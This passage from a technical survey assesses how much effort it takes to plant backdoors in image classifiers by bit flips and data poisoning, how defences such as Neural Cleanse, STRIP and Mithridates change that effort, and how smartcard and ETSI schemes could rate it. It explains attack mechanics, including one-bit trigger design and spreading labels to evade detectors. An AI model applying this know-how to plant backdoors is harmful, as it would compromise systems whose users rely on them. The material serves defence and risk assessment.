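The order was reversed on ImageNet, where the untargeted attack took 13 flips and the targeted one 32.6. The targeted figure covers only one of the 1,000 classes, "goose". An easier target or a better search might have needed fewer flips. The stopping rules also differed. The untargeted search stopped once accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while the targeted one continued until it had relabelled nearly every image or stopped improving. In a test on a real computer, two flips made the network classify 88.92 per cent of CIFAR-10 images as a chosen class.

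Keeping the network's normal behaviour can take more flips than choosing the label. Rakin and colleagues needed 3.2 flips on average to make a network label one CIFAR-10 class as another when they ignored the damage to other classes, and 12.2 to keep accuracy at 88.3 per cent. That was the highest accuracy they kept on ResNet-20, and for some pairs of classes the average fell as low as 31.3 per cent.

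Attacks that use a trigger involve a similar trade-off. In the original tests of Targeted Bit Trojan on a larger network, flipping 84 bits gave a success rate of 91.93 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9 to 82.28 per cent. Flipping 413 bits raised the success rate only slightly, to 93.23 per cent, but kept clean accuracy at 89.09 per cent.

### When one flip is enough

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor with a trigger and a chosen label by flipping only one bit in a network with 32-bit weights. Its success rate averaged 99.6 per cent, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

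Earlier methods usually started with a trigger and searched for bits to match it, but OneFlip chooses the bit first. In the last layer, it picks a weight that connects a neuron to the target class and can be increased by flipping one bit, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. It then designs a trigger that raises the neuron's output, say from 0.1 to 10. With the trigger, the neuron adds $10 \times 1.5 = 15$ to the target class's score. On a clean image it adds only 0.15, up from 0.075 before the flip, so the network's answer rarely changes. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* also presents a one-flip attack on quantised networks.

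The targeted backdoor takes one bit flip. By the inclusion argument, an untargeted backdoor on the same inputs takes at most one. An attack that works by flipping bits needs at least one, so the minimum is one flip for both goals. Other researchers had already used a single flip to make networks fail on ordinary inputs, without a trigger.

Although both attacks need one flip, their total effort may differ, because the attacker must also find a suitable bit in a memory cell that can be flipped. Roy and colleagues give the share of vulnerable cells as only 0.05 per cent, with a different pattern on every device. An attacker who accepts any wrong label may therefore have an advantage. Suppose that 200 bits would each work for one particular label, and that the attacker can't move the network to another part of memory. The chance that at least one of these bits is in a vulnerable cell is $1-0.9995^{200}$,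 or about 10 per cent. If each of nine wrong labels has 200 suitable bits, the chance for any of them is $1-0.9995^{1800}$, or about 59 per cent. In this example, each attack needs one flip, but the second is possible on far more machines. The figure of 200 is invented, and the calculation ignores that some cells flip in only one direction.

An attacker can also reduce the number of bit flips needed by doing more work earlier. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023), the attacker helps to train the network and releases a version that behaves normally but becomes malicious after one bit flip on average. The flip count does not include the work done during training.

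### Choosing the label later, or attacking more inputs

A more demanding attacker may want to choose the label when using the backdoor. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) trained a second network alongside the classifier. This network takes an image and a requested class and produces a faint trigger for that class. They compared this with the simpler method of planting a different patch for each class, and tested every possible wrong label on every test image.

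| Dataset | Classes | Patches, 10% poisoned | Patches, 50% poisoned | Marksman, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 37.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.9% |

Patch triggers needed a lot of poisoned data to keep the choice of label open. At the lower poisoning rate, the attack on Tiny ImageNet did no better than chance. At the higher rate the patches worked, but clean accuracy fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. Marksman worked at the lower rate and reduced clean accuracy by at most one point, but it requires the attacker to control training and build the trigger generator.

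The attacker doesn't always need to control the victim's training. Doan and colleagues also froze a trained generator, used it to poison training data, and trained new classifiers on that data from scratch. Success rates stayed above 99 per cent, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. In this case, the attacker's work is to train the generator and a stand-in classifier beforehand.

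Marksman can also meet the less demanding goals. An attacker who wants any error can request any label except the true one, which removes the 90 per cent limit on an all-to-one backdoor, and can spread the errors by requesting labels at random. Marksman's 100 per cent success rate on CIFAR-10 is about the same as CUBA's, so the two papers provide no evidence that giving up the choice of label saves effort. But both rates are so close to the maximum that they would hardly reflect a difference in effort.

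An attack can also become harder because it has to work on more inputs. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes an attack in which the trigger is the type of processor. The attacker first adjusts the network until it scores two classes almost equally for a selected image. Small changes to the weights, or to the order in which the processor adds numbers, then make the network classify the image differently on two types of processor. With one image, the attack worked more than 94 per cent of the time for almost every pair of processors. The success rate fell as the attacker added images but stayed above 50 per cent for up to four. The attack was ineffective on larger sets.

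An attack succeeds in these tests if the two processors give different labels, whatever those labels are. The decline therefore measures the difficulty of attacking several inputs at once, not the work needed to get a chosen label. Choosing the label would probably take more work in this attack, because the method can use whichever class is already close to the correct one, while an attacker who wants a particular label might have to bring a distant class up to the tie.

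### A fair test

None of these experiments measures the least effort needed for each goal under the same conditions. *BadBone* comes closest, but its main comparison uses a single budget. The bit-flip table has no untargeted attack with a trigger, and the traffic-sign step count has no untargeted figure. A direct test could use ordinary data poisoning, where the two goals differ only in the labels on the poisoned images.

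CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the test could put the trigger on images from five of them and use the other five as target labels, one at a time. Every attack would then be evaluated on the same 5,000 test images, none of which already belongs to the target class.

| Condition | Setting for every attack |
|---|---|
| Network and training | One architecture with the same settings, trained from ten different random starts |
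| Access | The attacker can add labelled images and nothing else |
| Trigger | The same square, in the same position |
| Budget | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 poisoned images |
| Clean accuracy | Within one percentage point of an honest network |
| Success | At least 95% of the 5,000 triggered test images |
| Baseline | Honest networks tested on the same triggered images |

For each target, the result is the smallest budget that meets both the success and accuracy conditions in at least eight of the ten runs. The untargeted attacker should be able to use any of the five all-to-one attacks, next-class labels or random wrong labels, and the one that needs the fewest images sets the untargeted result. If the test allowed only random labels, a poor method could make the easier, untargeted goal look harder, as happened with the 28 flips.

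The success threshold has to be above 90 per cent, because random answers would reach that on the untargeted goal. It also has to be the same for both goals. If each threshold were set halfway between random answers and perfect success, an attack would need 95 per cent for any wrong label but only 55 per cent for a chosen one. A targeted attack could then meet its own threshold without meeting the untargeted one, and the inclusion argument would no longer apply.

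Suppose the five target labels need 40, 40, 80, 80 and 160 poisoned images, and the best untargeted method needs 40. An attacker who wants one of the two easiest labels needs no extra images, while one who wants the hardest label needs four times as many. Reporting only the average of 80 would hide this difference. Testers should also record how much work it takes to find the easiest label, because an attacker who can't train trial networks may have to guess.

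The full test combines seven labelling rules, six budgets and ten random starts, so it needs 420 backdoored networks, plus ten networks without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues trained far more for their study of trigger design.

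## Allowing for defences

The estimates so far mostly assume that the network's owner checks only its accuracy on clean images. Schröder and Breier, for instance, deliberately left their traffic-sign classifier undefended. A more careful owner might inspect the training data, test the finished network for backdoors, or repair it as a precaution. Each of these defences changes a different entry on the attacker's record sheet.

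If inspecting the training data removes a share $r$ of the poisoned samples and the attack needs $n$ to survive, the attacker has to submit about $n/(1-r)$. Testing the finished network does not change that number, but it adds a chance that the attack fails at the end. A repair lowers the success rate, so the assessor has to find the smallest budget that still reaches the end point after the repair. Some defences do not change the effort an attack takes. For example, inspecting the training data does not stop someone who edits the finished weights.

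An inspection can remove fewer poisoned samples than expected if it assumes that they all carry the same label. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing only the images' labels. In one case, the attacker changed 1,500 labels to make the network mistake trucks for deer. Of these, 1,209 became "deer" and 291 became something else, so an inspector who looked only at images labelled "deer" could remove at most 81 per cent of the poisoned samples. In a similar attack to make the network mistake dogs for cats, 1,499 of the 1,500 new labels were "cat", so inspecting only images with that label could have found almost all the poisoned samples.

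### Reconstructing a trigger for each label

For every label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to clean images from the other classes. In a network without a backdoor, the pattern usually has to be fairly large, because it must override whatever the image shows. In a backdoored network, the search for the attacker's label finds something like the attacker's sticker, which is much smaller than the patterns for the other labels. Neural Cleanse flags the network as backdoored when one label has an unusually small pattern.

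The method relies on all triggered inputs getting the same target label. Suppose a backdoor instead gives each of ten classes the next class's label. For any given label, the attacker's trigger then works on only one of the nine other classes. A pattern that moves all nine to that label has to be larger, so no label's pattern is unusually small.

Xiang and colleagues search for a separate pattern for each pair of source class and target label, which takes 90 searches with ten classes and 1,806 with 43. This can find all-to-all backdoors, but it risks false alarms, because a small pattern may also cause misclassification between a few pairs of classes in a clean network. They therefore check whether a pattern found for one pair also works for others. If a sticker makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs and speed-limit signs as warning signs, the pattern recovered from the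 first pair should also work on the second. A pattern that exploits an accidental weakness between two classes is less likely to work for other pairs. Their detector was more accurate than earlier ones by 17 per cent on CIFAR-10, 4 per cent on traffic signs and 8 per cent on Imagenette.

This removes the need for a single target label, but the method still assumes that each source class has only one. It was not designed to find random-label backdoors, which make the network classify some stop signs as speed-limit signs and others as warning signs.

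### Checking whether the label stays fixed

STRIP checks inputs while the network is in use by blending each one with other images. A clean stop sign blended this way gets a variety of labels. If the sign carries the trigger of an all-to-one backdoor, the network keeps labelling it "speed limit", and STRIP flags the input because its label is unusually stable. SCALE-UP also checks for unusually stable labels, but it multiplies the input's pixel values instead of blending images.

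These detectors rely on the trigger alone determining the label. They can still work when an attacker has planted several triggers, each with its own label, because each triggered image keeps its trigger's label. They work less well when one trigger produces different labels for images of different classes, because the label then also depends on the object in the picture, which the blending disturbs.

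On the record sheet, a detector that blocks triggered images lowers the success rate per attempt but leaves the effort of planting the backdoor unchanged. If a trigger works 95 per cent of the time and the detector stops 90 per cent of triggered images, the attacker succeeds with about 9.5 per cent of them.

### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains the network on clean data. The assumption is that the backdoor depends on neurons that respond to little except the trigger. The procedure doesn't use a target label, so in principle it should work equally well when the errors are spread across classes. Some other repairs do need the label. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), for example, uses the target class's position in the network's internal activity. Its basic version cannot identify the source and target classes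 of an all-to-all backdoor, so the owner must list them or use a variant that needs no target.

Wang and colleagues tested six defences, including Neural Cleanse, SCALE-UP and fine-pruning, on CIFAR-10 networks with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. When the backdoor had one target label, the defences reduced its success rate from 97.4 per cent to less than 12.1 per cent. With two to ten target labels, none of the six worked reliably, and the success rate stayed above 70 per cent in half of the settings. Fine-pruning was unreliable in these tests even though it does not depend on the target label.

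The number of target labels can matter even to a defence that does not search for a target label. Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the six, relies on the network learning the backdoor faster than its ordinary task. That is reasonable to expect if the network only has to connect a square with "speed limit". If it also has to recognise the object and look up a different label for each class, the backdoor may be no easier to learn than the ordinary task.

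A spread backdoor takes more effort to plant in an undefended network, but the same difficulty can therefore protect it in a defended one. In Wang and colleagues' tests without defences, single-label backdoors did far better than spread ones at low poisoning rates, but an assessor can't assume that this ranking holds when the network is defended.

A defence can also widen the gap in effort between causing any wrong label and causing a particular one. If the owner's test catches most backdoors that use a single target label, an attacker who accepts any wrong label can switch to a backdoor that spreads triggered inputs across several labels, but an attacker who needs the network to label every triggered sign "speed limit" does not have that option.

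### Making the attacker supply more data

*Mithridates* measures how much poisoned data ordinary training tolerates before the network learns a backdoor, and calls this natural resistance. The researchers trained networks with increasing shares of poisoned data and plotted the backdoor's success rate. The resistance point is the share at which the curve stops getting steeper. In practice, they used the share at which the success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

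An owner doesn't know which backdoor to expect, so the measurement uses a deliberately easy one. Its trigger is an artificial pattern that covers 5 per cent of the input and always leads to the same label. Realistic triggers are smaller or more complicated and should need more data, so the result is a rough lower limit. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006 per cent of the training set, or three images.

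The second stage is a search for training settings that raise the resistance point, such as a different learning rate, a different batch size or deliberate noise in the labels. Many owners already search through such settings for the most accurate network, but this search also penalises settings that let the easy backdoor succeed. The table gives the resistance point before and after this search, and the last column converts the percentages into numbers of training examples.

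| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Resistance point before (%) | Resistance point after (%) | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 92.7 | 90.5 | 0.035 | 0.120 | 21 → 72 |
| Smiling or not | 92.8 | 91.4 | 0.031 | 0.121 | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9 | 54.6 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 51 → 128 |
| Text entailment | 70.2 | 68.9 | 0.402 | 1.566 | 10 → 39 |

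*Mithridates* summarises the gain as three to five times, though it was only 2.5 times for ImageNet. This measures the attacker's effort more directly than a detection rate does. An attacker who contributes data through many accounts has to create each one and get it past the moderators, so the effort grows roughly in proportion to the data they control. In federated learning, where a model trains on its users' own devices, effort can be measured by the number of users the attacker must control. With CIFAR-10 split among 100 users, that number was four before the tuning and nine after it.

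The settings also helped against more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. The number of images needed rose from 97 to 294 for a single-pixel trigger, from 9 to 33 for a clean-label attack, and from about 27 to 72 for a backdoor with two target labels, one for each half of the classes.

Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy much more. Raising CIFAR-10's resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points, to 46.9 per cent. Losses on rare classes are also hard to see in the average. When the researchers cut the number of cat photographs to 500, the more resistant settings made the network worse at recognising cats. Training that keeps a network from learning small groups of unusual examples will also keep it from learning some genuine ones.

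The search also takes up the owner's processor time. On CIFAR-10 it required 459 networks, and the two measurements required another 54. At eight to ten minutes per network, the total is roughly 70 to 85 hours.

A resistance point marks about half the maximum success, so an attacker who needs 95 per cent success will need more poisoned data. It is also specific to one training set. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, applying the same percentage to a larger dataset will overstate its resistance.

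### How far to trust a reported defence

An assessor should check how the researchers tested a published result before entering it on the sheet. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73 per cent tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only 58 per cent considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, and about 5 per cent reported how long the defence takes to run. The sheet's starting point should therefore state whether the attacker knows what the owner will do.

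They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. The table shows averages for some of the defences on CIFAR-100, in percentages.

| Defence | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Metasift | 22.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Neural attention distillation | 33.2 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
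| PDB | 36.7 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 63.2 | 62.4 |

AIBD scores best against the attacks because it ruins the network. Even with no attack, the network mislabels 96 per cent of clean images after AIBD is applied. The targeted formula counts these errors as successes for the defence, while the untargeted formula counts them as successes for the attacker, so the unattacked network used as a baseline has to go through the same defence.

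Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where it held attack success to 1 per cent or less and kept accuracy between roughly 66 and 80 per cent. Repeating the same CIFAR-100 experiment ten times gave widely varying success rates for more than half of the defences, so a single published figure may come from a lucky run. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so some defences might do better with careful tuning.

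What the defence examines also matters. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the images, in the network's internal activity and in its weights. They then ranked the attacks by each measure and calculated how closely the rankings matched, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Rankings from different image measures matched fairly well, with an average of 0.69. The figure was −0.09 between images and internal activity, and −0.28 between images and weights. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places.

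A small trace can also mean that the backdoor failed. Adap-Patch left the smallest traces in internal activity, but on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of the data poisoned it worked only 30.1 per cent of the time. It still ranked first when Tajalli and colleagues excluded networks with success rates below 80 per cent, but that ranking depended on a single network. They also tried ten defences and warn that a failed defence doesn't prove there was no trace to find, so on the sheet a passed test should count only as passing that test.

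### When the trigger seldom works

Riaz and Yu lowered the success rates of ordinary all-to-one backdoors by weakening the link between the trigger and the target label, while keeping the networks accurate on clean images. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other detectors recognised the original backdoors but missed the weakened ones. One of them, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores the network by how well that trigger works. On CIFAR-10, a network with the original backdoor scored 0.91, one with the weakened backdoor 0.16 and one without a backdoor 0.11.

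The weakened networks still had a bias towards the target label. Riaz and Yu measured this bias by optimisation effort. They changed an image in small steps, each chosen to make the target label more likely, and counted the steps until the network gave that label. Clean images took about 30 steps on average. Triggered images that had not activated the weakened backdoor took about two. The success rate counts only the images that are given the target label, so it doesn't measure how close the others are to getting it.

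The comparison changes two things, since the 30-step baseline uses clean images on an honest network and the two-step result uses triggered images on a weakened one. Testing triggered images on an honest network would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger's appearance. The number of steps also depends on the size of each step, so assessors can't compare counts across studies that use different step sizes. Reaching any wrong label should take no more steps than reaching a chosen one, even on an honest network, so each goal needs its own baseline.

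A low success rate can be enough if the attacker has many inputs to choose from. A sticker on one stop sign has to work on that sign, but someone uploading pictures to a website may have many to choose from. If each picture has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 64 per cent. An assessor who recorded a 5 per cent success rate as a failed attack would therefore be wrong in the case of the website.

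### Revising one estimate

Suppose a company trains a ten-class image classifier on 50,000 photographs submitted by the public. An attacker wants the classifier to give a chosen label to about half of the images that have one bright pixel added. The company accepts ten photographs per account, and each account takes the attacker 15 minutes to set up. These details are invented, but the accuracy figures and the number of images needed come from the single-pixel test in *Mithridates*.

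The company first adopts the more resistant training settings. It then adds the label check that Turner and colleagues tried, discarding the 300 photographs whose labels fit worst. In their test, the check caught about 20 of 100 poisoned images, so $r = 0.2$ and the attacker has to submit $294/0.8 \approx 368$ poisoned images.

| Entry | No defence | Resistant settings | Resistant settings and label check |
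|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and end point | One chosen label, about half the time | The same | The same |
| Clean accuracy | 89.6% | 87.1% | About 87.1% |
| Poisoned images that must survive | 97 | 294 | 294 |
| Poisoned images submitted | 97 | 294 | 368 |
| Accounts | 10 | 30 | 37 |
| Time spent on accounts | 2.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 9.25 hours |
| Different steps | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The attacker now spends almost four times as long on accounts but still takes the same eight steps as in the yellow-square example. An assessor who reported only steps would conclude that the two defences achieved nothing. The figure of 368 is approximate because the company discards a fixed number of photographs, so the share it catches may change as the attacker submits more.

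If the company also tests the finished network by reconstructing triggers, these rows stay the same, but the sheet needs a new row for the chance of passing the test. Suppose the test catches four out of five backdoors of this kind (another invented figure). A company that finds a backdoor will probably look for the accounts that supplied it, so the attacker may not get a second attempt. "One attempt, with a 20 per cent chance of passing" is therefore a safer entry than an average of 1,840 photographs per success.

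For an attacker who would accept any wrong label, the same sheet gives an upper limit on the triggered images it covers. Spreading the labels might improve the chance of passing, but it might also take more than 294 surviving images. The assessor would need to measure both effects before entering a lower estimate.

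## Turning the measurements into a rating

An assessor who has filled in record sheets for two attacks may still not know which is harder. One might take an untrained person three weeks, and the other might take an expert an afternoon. Laboratories that test the chips in bank cards and passports deal with the same problem by giving each attack a points score for effort, called its attack potential.

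The scoring rules come from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapts them to smartcards for the EU's certification scheme in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a February 2025 draft of version 2. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) then made version 2 binding for certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), dates the final text to 16 December 2025 and lists no later version.

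### How the points work

The scheme has six factors. Elapsed time is how long the attack takes. Expertise runs from a layman, through a proficient attacker who can follow existing instructions, to an expert who can put a newly published attack into practice or invent one. Knowledge of the target depends on how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. Access is the number of samples (copies of the product) that the attacker has to try or destroy. Equipment is rated mainly by purchase price, with anything up to €10,000 counted as standard and anything over €200,000 as bespoke. Open samples are special test copies that let the attacker bypass protections or choose the secret keys.

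| Factor | Levels, with points for identification | Points for exploitation, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0, under a day 1, under a week 2, under a month 3, over a month 5, over four months 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, several kinds of expert 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6, known to a few individuals 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
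| Access to the target | Under 10 samples 0, under 30 samples 1, under 100 samples 2, over 100 samples 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, several bespoke 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 | Not allowed |

In the identification phase, an attacker devises an attack, shows that it works, and produces a script with step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows the script against another copy of the product. The evaluator rates both phases and adds the points. ENISA concedes in a footnote that assuming attackers share the script is the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not.

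| Strongest attackers the product resists | Total points needed |
|---|---|
| High potential | At least 31 |
| Moderate potential | 25 to 30 |
| Enhanced-basic potential | 21 to 24 |
| Basic potential | 16 to 20 |
| None (the product gets no rating) | 15 or fewer |

A higher total means a harder attack. If the easiest successful attack scores 18, the product resists attackers with basic potential. If that attack scores 15 or less, the product doesn't resist even those attackers.

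Time spent repeating an attack earns more points than the same time spent devising it. Six days earn 4 points for repetition and 2 for development. The traffic-sign attack's training run of about 17 minutes earns none in either phase. Months of development earn 5 or 6 points, and needing an expert adds another 5. Once a method is mature, however, the certification body sets a date after which evaluators stop counting the time and expertise that went into inventing it. The scheme covers smartcards and similar devices, so it sets no such date for backdoors, and an assessor has to decide whether a published method still counts as new.

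### Rating a path instead of adding its steps

*RMF* cites an earlier edition of the same rules, Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), for the practice of recording effort in steps. In that edition, an attack path consists of one or more attack steps, and the evaluator has to analyse and test each of them. But individual steps get no points, because "identification and exploitation need only be computed for the entire attack path", a sentence the 2025 document keeps unchanged. Adding up steps is therefore Schröder and Breier's own idea, and neither edition supports it.

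The two editions have the same bands and almost the same points. The 2013 table has no row for attacks that take over four months, and it gives at most 6 points for open samples instead of 9.

The traffic-sign attack's 21 steps should not be confused with 21 points, which would put an attack in the enhanced-basic band.

Rating the path avoids the main weakness of step counting. An assessor can split "prepare the photographs" into three steps without changing the score, because the attacker still needs the same time, skill and equipment. If an attack needs several kinds of equipment or knowledge, usually only the highest level counts toward the score.

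The same rule can make a long attack look easier than it is. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) notes that the smartcard method doesn't really consider attacks made of several parts. He chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and software. His example is an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that exploits four vulnerabilities in turn. Each vulnerability alone earns 6 to 8 points for identification, for up to a month's work by one expert with standard equipment.

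Adding the four ratings would give 24 to 32 points. Under the path rule, the expertise counts once (5 points), the standard equipment counts once (1 point), and the combined time adds 5 or 6 points, for a total of 11 or 12. The first total is too high, because someone who was an expert for the first vulnerability doesn't have to become one again for the fourth. But 12 points seems low for an attack that fails if any one of the four vulnerabilities is missing.

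### An illustrative pair of ratings

The ratings below are illustrative, and no laboratory has made or checked them. An attacker wants a network to misread stop signs that have a yellow square on them, and contributes labelled photographs to a public collection that the victim uses for training. Every photograph has the label "speed limit" in the targeted attack, but can have any wrong label in the untargeted one.

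The method and the software are public. Choosing the trigger and testing it on a stand-in network takes three weeks. The collection accepts ten photographs a day from each person. Suppose the untargeted attack needs 40 photographs and the targeted one 160, the invented figures used earlier for the easiest and hardest labels. One person would then need 4 days to submit the photographs for the untargeted attack and 16 days for the targeted one.

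| Factor | Targeted, identification | Targeted, exploitation | Untargeted, identification | Untargeted, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 2 (proficient) | 0 (layman) | 2 (proficient) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 (standard) | 2 (standard) | 1 (standard) | 2 (standard) |
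| Open samples | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| **Sum** | **6** | **8** | **6** | **6** |

The targeted attack scores 14 in total and the untargeted one 12. They differ only in the elapsed time for exploitation, because the difficult label needs more photographs. An attacker who wants one of the easiest labels needs 40 photographs, as in the untargeted attack, and also scores 12. Both attackers need the class names, an image editor and an ordinary computer, so the other factors score the same. Identification could take longer for a difficult label if the attacker had to try several triggers, but under this scoring an extra week would not change the total unless it made the work last more than a month.

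Both totals fall in the lowest band, though the targeted one is only two points below the next. If a second assessor thought that following the script takes a proficient attacker, both attacks would gain 2 points, bringing the targeted attack to 16 and the untargeted one to 14. The product would then be rated as resisting attackers with basic potential if they need the difficult label, but would get no rating if any wrong label will do. A disagreement about skill, which has nothing to do with labels, would put the two goals in different bands, so an assessor should publish the points for each factor as well as the band.

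If the attacker had to invent the method, identification would take an expert and perhaps more than four months. That would add 6 points to each attack, for totals of 20 and 18. In this example, inventing the method adds three times as many points as needing the difficult label.

Scales outside the smartcard industry give development time more weight. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) discusses how engineers rate attacks on car electronics, using an example scale on which an attack gets 4 points if it takes up to a month and 17 if it takes up to six months. The first person to attack a family of components may need months to study it, but once somebody publishes the procedure, a follower needs only the instructions and the same equipment. In the paper's examples, publication changes the points for time and expertise by up to 16. The widest of the scale's three lower bands covers 14 points,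 so a publication can move an attack by more than a whole band, and a rating therefore needs a date.

### What doesn't carry over from smartcards

The access factor makes sense for objects that an attacker has to buy and may destroy. If a manufacturer makes 20,000 cards, ENISA treats an attack as impractical when devising it takes 1,025 or more of them. An attacker can make a thousand copies of a downloadable network as easily as one, so the access factor would almost always be zero.

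The attacker's main constraint may be getting a chance to deliver the backdoor. In the earlier example of the company that screens pictures, only four engineers could replace the model on its servers. The smartcard table has no row for this constraint because it uses the number of samples in place of "window of opportunity", a factor in the general Common Criteria method.

ETSI, the standards body whose risk categories Schröder and Breier used, keeps an opportunity factor in *TS 102 165-1* (2025), its method for assessing risks in telecommunications. An attack that anyone can attempt at any time gets 0 points for opportunity, one that needs a month or more of access gets 10, and one that can't be finished in the time available gets 999. For an outsider who can't reach the company's servers, 999 is a more accurate score than a low one based on how easy it is to edit a copy of the model.

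Copying also reduces the effort needed to attack each further victim. In smartcard ratings, exploitation adds no points when the identification phase has already revealed a master key that every card shares. A backdoored network that thousands of people download is similar, because anybody who knows the trigger can use it against every copy. A total of 14 points may then describe the effort of attacking all the victims. The attacker still has to present the trigger each time, which is trivial for an uploaded picture but requires another trip for every stop sign. O'Donoghue raises a related problem with connected devices. Each one usually has its own key, so the disaster is an attack that scales to other devices, not the loss of one key.

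Public toolkits lower the equipment rating as well as the expertise rating. ENISA classes simple downloaded scripts and high-end graphics cards as standard equipment. When attackers use AI software, however, ETSI counts the work of developing training data and applying it to a live system as bespoke equipment, even on ordinary hardware. The clause seems to be about AI as a tool for attacking other systems, but an assessor could reasonably apply it to poisoned training data. The yellow-square attack would then get 7 points for equipment on ETSI's scale instead of 0.

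AI agents make the expertise factor harder to rate. ENISA's definition of an expert includes the ability to implement a newly published attack. Agents did much of this work in the 2026 experiments that edited backdoors into finished models for about $20 each. A person who pays for such an agent could count as a layman with standard equipment, which would remove 5 points from identification and 4 from exploitation compared with an expert working alone. But that rating would leave out the work of building the agent's tools. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic for people who rate software attacks. Until they agree on a rule, an assessor can give two ratings, one for an attacker with a suitable agent and one for an attacker without one.

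Some researchers have changed the factors to fit their own field. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which rates attacks on car cameras, leaves out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics that would distort its meaning. It also replaces the usual access conditions with the distance at which the original researchers tested each attack. These changes may suit cameras, but the resulting totals are not comparable with ratings that include time.

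### Combining effort with damage

An attack that anyone could carry out may do little harm, or nobody may want to try it, so a low attack potential doesn't by itself mean a high risk. ETSI's method therefore takes several more steps to get from effort to risk.

The assessor adds the points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, without separating identification from exploitation. The total gives a rating from basic (0 to 9 points) to beyond high (more than 24). The assessor also judges how capable and motivated the likely attackers are, which gives a threat level. A table combines the rating with the threat level into a likelihood from 1 to 3. The assessor multiplies the likelihood by an impact from 1 to 3 to get the risk.

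| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1 | 1, minor | 2, minor | 3, major |
| Likelihood 2 | 2, minor | 4, major | 6, critical |
| Likelihood 3 | 3, major | 6, critical | 9, critical |

A minor risk doesn't call for countermeasures, because the attack is unlikely or threatens nothing essential. A major risk is a likely threat to relevant assets, and the organisation should take it seriously even though the damage is unlikely to be fatal. The organisation should reduce critical risks as fast as possible.

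The two yellow-square attacks are further apart on this scale. Identification and exploitation together take 37 days for the targeted attack, which scores 7 points, and 25 days for the untargeted one, which scores 4. Both attacks get 3 more points for requiring a proficient attacker. If the other factors are zero, the totals are 10 and 7, so the targeted attack rates as enhanced-basic and the untargeted attack as basic.

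If the likely attacker is interested but has very modest resources, ETSI's tables give a low threat level. The likelihood is then 2 for the targeted attack and 3 for the untargeted one. With an impact of 2, the targeted attack is a major risk and the untargeted attack is a critical one. If the attacker has somewhat better resources, both likelihoods are 3 and both risks are critical. Needing a particular label therefore lowers the risk here only when the attacker has very modest resources.

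The assessor can also raise the impact for an attack repeated many times. ETSI adds up to 2 points for intensity but caps the impact at 3. A sticker that affects every car on a busy road might qualify.

Schröder and Breier didn't get their "critical" rating from this calculation. They don't estimate the attacker's motivation or a likelihood, and their damage figure is a sum of accuracy scores, not an impact from 1 to 3. *RMF* mentions a risk matrix only as something to create once there is enough comparable data. Their rating may still be right. A car that runs a stop sign can kill someone, so an impact of 3 is reasonable, and the risk is then critical if the likelihood is at least 2 and major if it is 1. Their measurements can't determine which rating applies, because neither 21 steps nor 17 minutes translates into a likelihood.

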